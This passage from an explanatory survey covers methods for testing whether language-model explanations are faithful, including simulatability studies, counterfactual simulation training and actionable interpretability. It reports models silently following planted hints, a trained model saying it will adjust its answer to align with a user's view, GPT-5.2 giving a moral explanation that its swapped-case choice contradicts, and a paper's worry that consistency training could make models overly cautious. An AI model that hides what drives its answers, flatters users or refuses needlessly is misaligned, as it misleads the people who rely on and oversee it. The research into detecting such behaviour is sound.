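In the second and third tasks, the model had a strong default. When the default was the right rule, as it was for half the questions, the model would have given the same answer without the deciding example. Leave-one-out then had no effect to detect, which explains its success rate of about half. The default can't fully explain the differences between tasks, because it was about equally weak in the first and last tasks, where leave-one-out succeeded 92.2% and 51.1% of the time.

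When the model followed its default, it didn't need the example, so the low leave-one-out score may have been right and the test wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that models may solve such tasks in ways the designers didn't intend. They also found that gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the deciding example worked better. A method that passes the test on a small model may therefore fail on a larger one.

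Planted rules are also much simpler than most natural ones. A heat map that highlights "zib" and "wug" gets a perfect score, though it doesn't show that their order matters. Some evidence can't appear in a heat map. When Zhou and Shah planted words in only one class, a model could recognise the other class by the absence of those words. They had to leave that other class out of the scoring, because no explanation can highlight a word that isn't there.

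### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability tests apply to models that nobody has tampered with. Such a test measures whether a person or another model can predict a model's answers to new inputs better with an explanation than without one. The new inputs are usually counterfactuals, or altered versions of the original input. The test requires the model's answers but not its confidence.

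Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Without normalisation, explanations of an easily predicted model would always seem to help only a little.

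The researchers tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about records from real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models predicted that model's answer for a second record that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. The second record came from the same dataset, which avoids the implausible cases that random alterations produce.

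Explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. For roughly 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

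A plausible explanation could help a predictor even if it did not describe what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
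| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the substitute explanations produced 88 to 95% of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were explaining. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from sensible reasoning about the task, which these models largely share.

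People gained much less in Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how GPT-4 would answer a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
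| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Accuracy differed by about 14 predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Sometimes a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

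When language models made the predictions in the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the language models agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with language models as predictors, as in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, may therefore be a poor measure of how much an explanation helps a person.

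Like removal scores, simulatability can't distinguish two processes that always give the same answers, such as those of the two lenders who would refuse Alice for different reasons.

### Training explanations to match behaviour

If a good explanation lets others predict a model, developers can reward the model for writing such explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this mainly with hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning on the hinted question and predicted its answer to the counterfactual, the same question without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator got it right. Training then made the successful versions more probable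 and the failed ones less probable.

On SNLI, the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The explanations could improve even if the model kept following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion but gave other reasons for agreeing with it. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her.

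The improvement was narrow. Hase and Potts combined the two kinds of error into one score:

score = √(share of hint-driven answers caught × share of other answers correctly cleared)

Training Qwen3-235B, a large open model, raised this score from 34 to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57% for hints against one. When the counterfactuals were related questions instead of hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than better explanations. Training on hints did not carry over to the related questions, so the model probably did not learn a general ability to report its reasons.

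Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train for this kind of agreement more generally. They propose to maximise

usual training objective + λ × average consistency

where consistency is 0 if a model's answers fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets how much this counts. The answers can include the model's descriptions of itself, such as "I would refuse the first request but not the second".

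A model can become consistent by correcting the description or by changing its behaviour to fit it. Pres and colleagues see uses for both, but only a corrected description explains the model as it was. They note that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming overly cautious, which is one reason to keep the usual objective in the formula. Consistency may also reduce accuracy somewhat, and they cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more inclined to agree with users.

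### Judging explanations by what people do with them

A bank or hospital may care less about predicting a model than about catching its mistakes. The direct test is to give two groups the same task, such as finding a fault in a model, and show explanations to only one group. Zhou and Shah recommend judging explanations by the measurable difference they make, which they call demonstrable utility. They also cite studies that cast doubt on whether explanations help people find spurious patterns, check for unfairness or make decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring time and workload as well as accuracy, and counting how often people wrongly overrule the system.

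In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for this approach. They call research on explaining models actionable if it leads people to do something useful they would not otherwise have done. They grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" does badly on both. A study of robot learning does well because its researchers estimated which training demonstrations harmed a robot's performance, removed them, and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the data.

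Orgad and colleagues also object that researchers usually compare explanation methods only with each other. A method meant to change a model's behaviour should beat simpler options such as rewriting the prompt. In AxBench, a benchmark they cite, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than methods based on the model's internals. Some researchers reply that nobody can know in advance which basic discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every study to have an immediate application.

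A useful explanation may still be false, like the heat maps that marked random punctuation whenever the answer was wrong. Persuasive explanations can also make errors harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a model's explanations convincing even when its answers were wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to check, which seems to require less faithfulness. How much faithfulness matters depends on the action. A doctor who checks a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's records needs the argument to be sound, but it matters little whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. An engineer who wants a skin-cancer classifier to stop relying on rulers needs a faithful explanation, because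 an unfaithful one would lead to the wrong repair.

In the engineer's case, acting on the explanation can also test it. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a language model that sorts a list. If an explanation identifies the component that compares two items, altering that component should swap those items and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A wrong explanation is unlikely to predict such a specific result by luck. However, if other components compensate for the change, a correct explanation could still fail the test.
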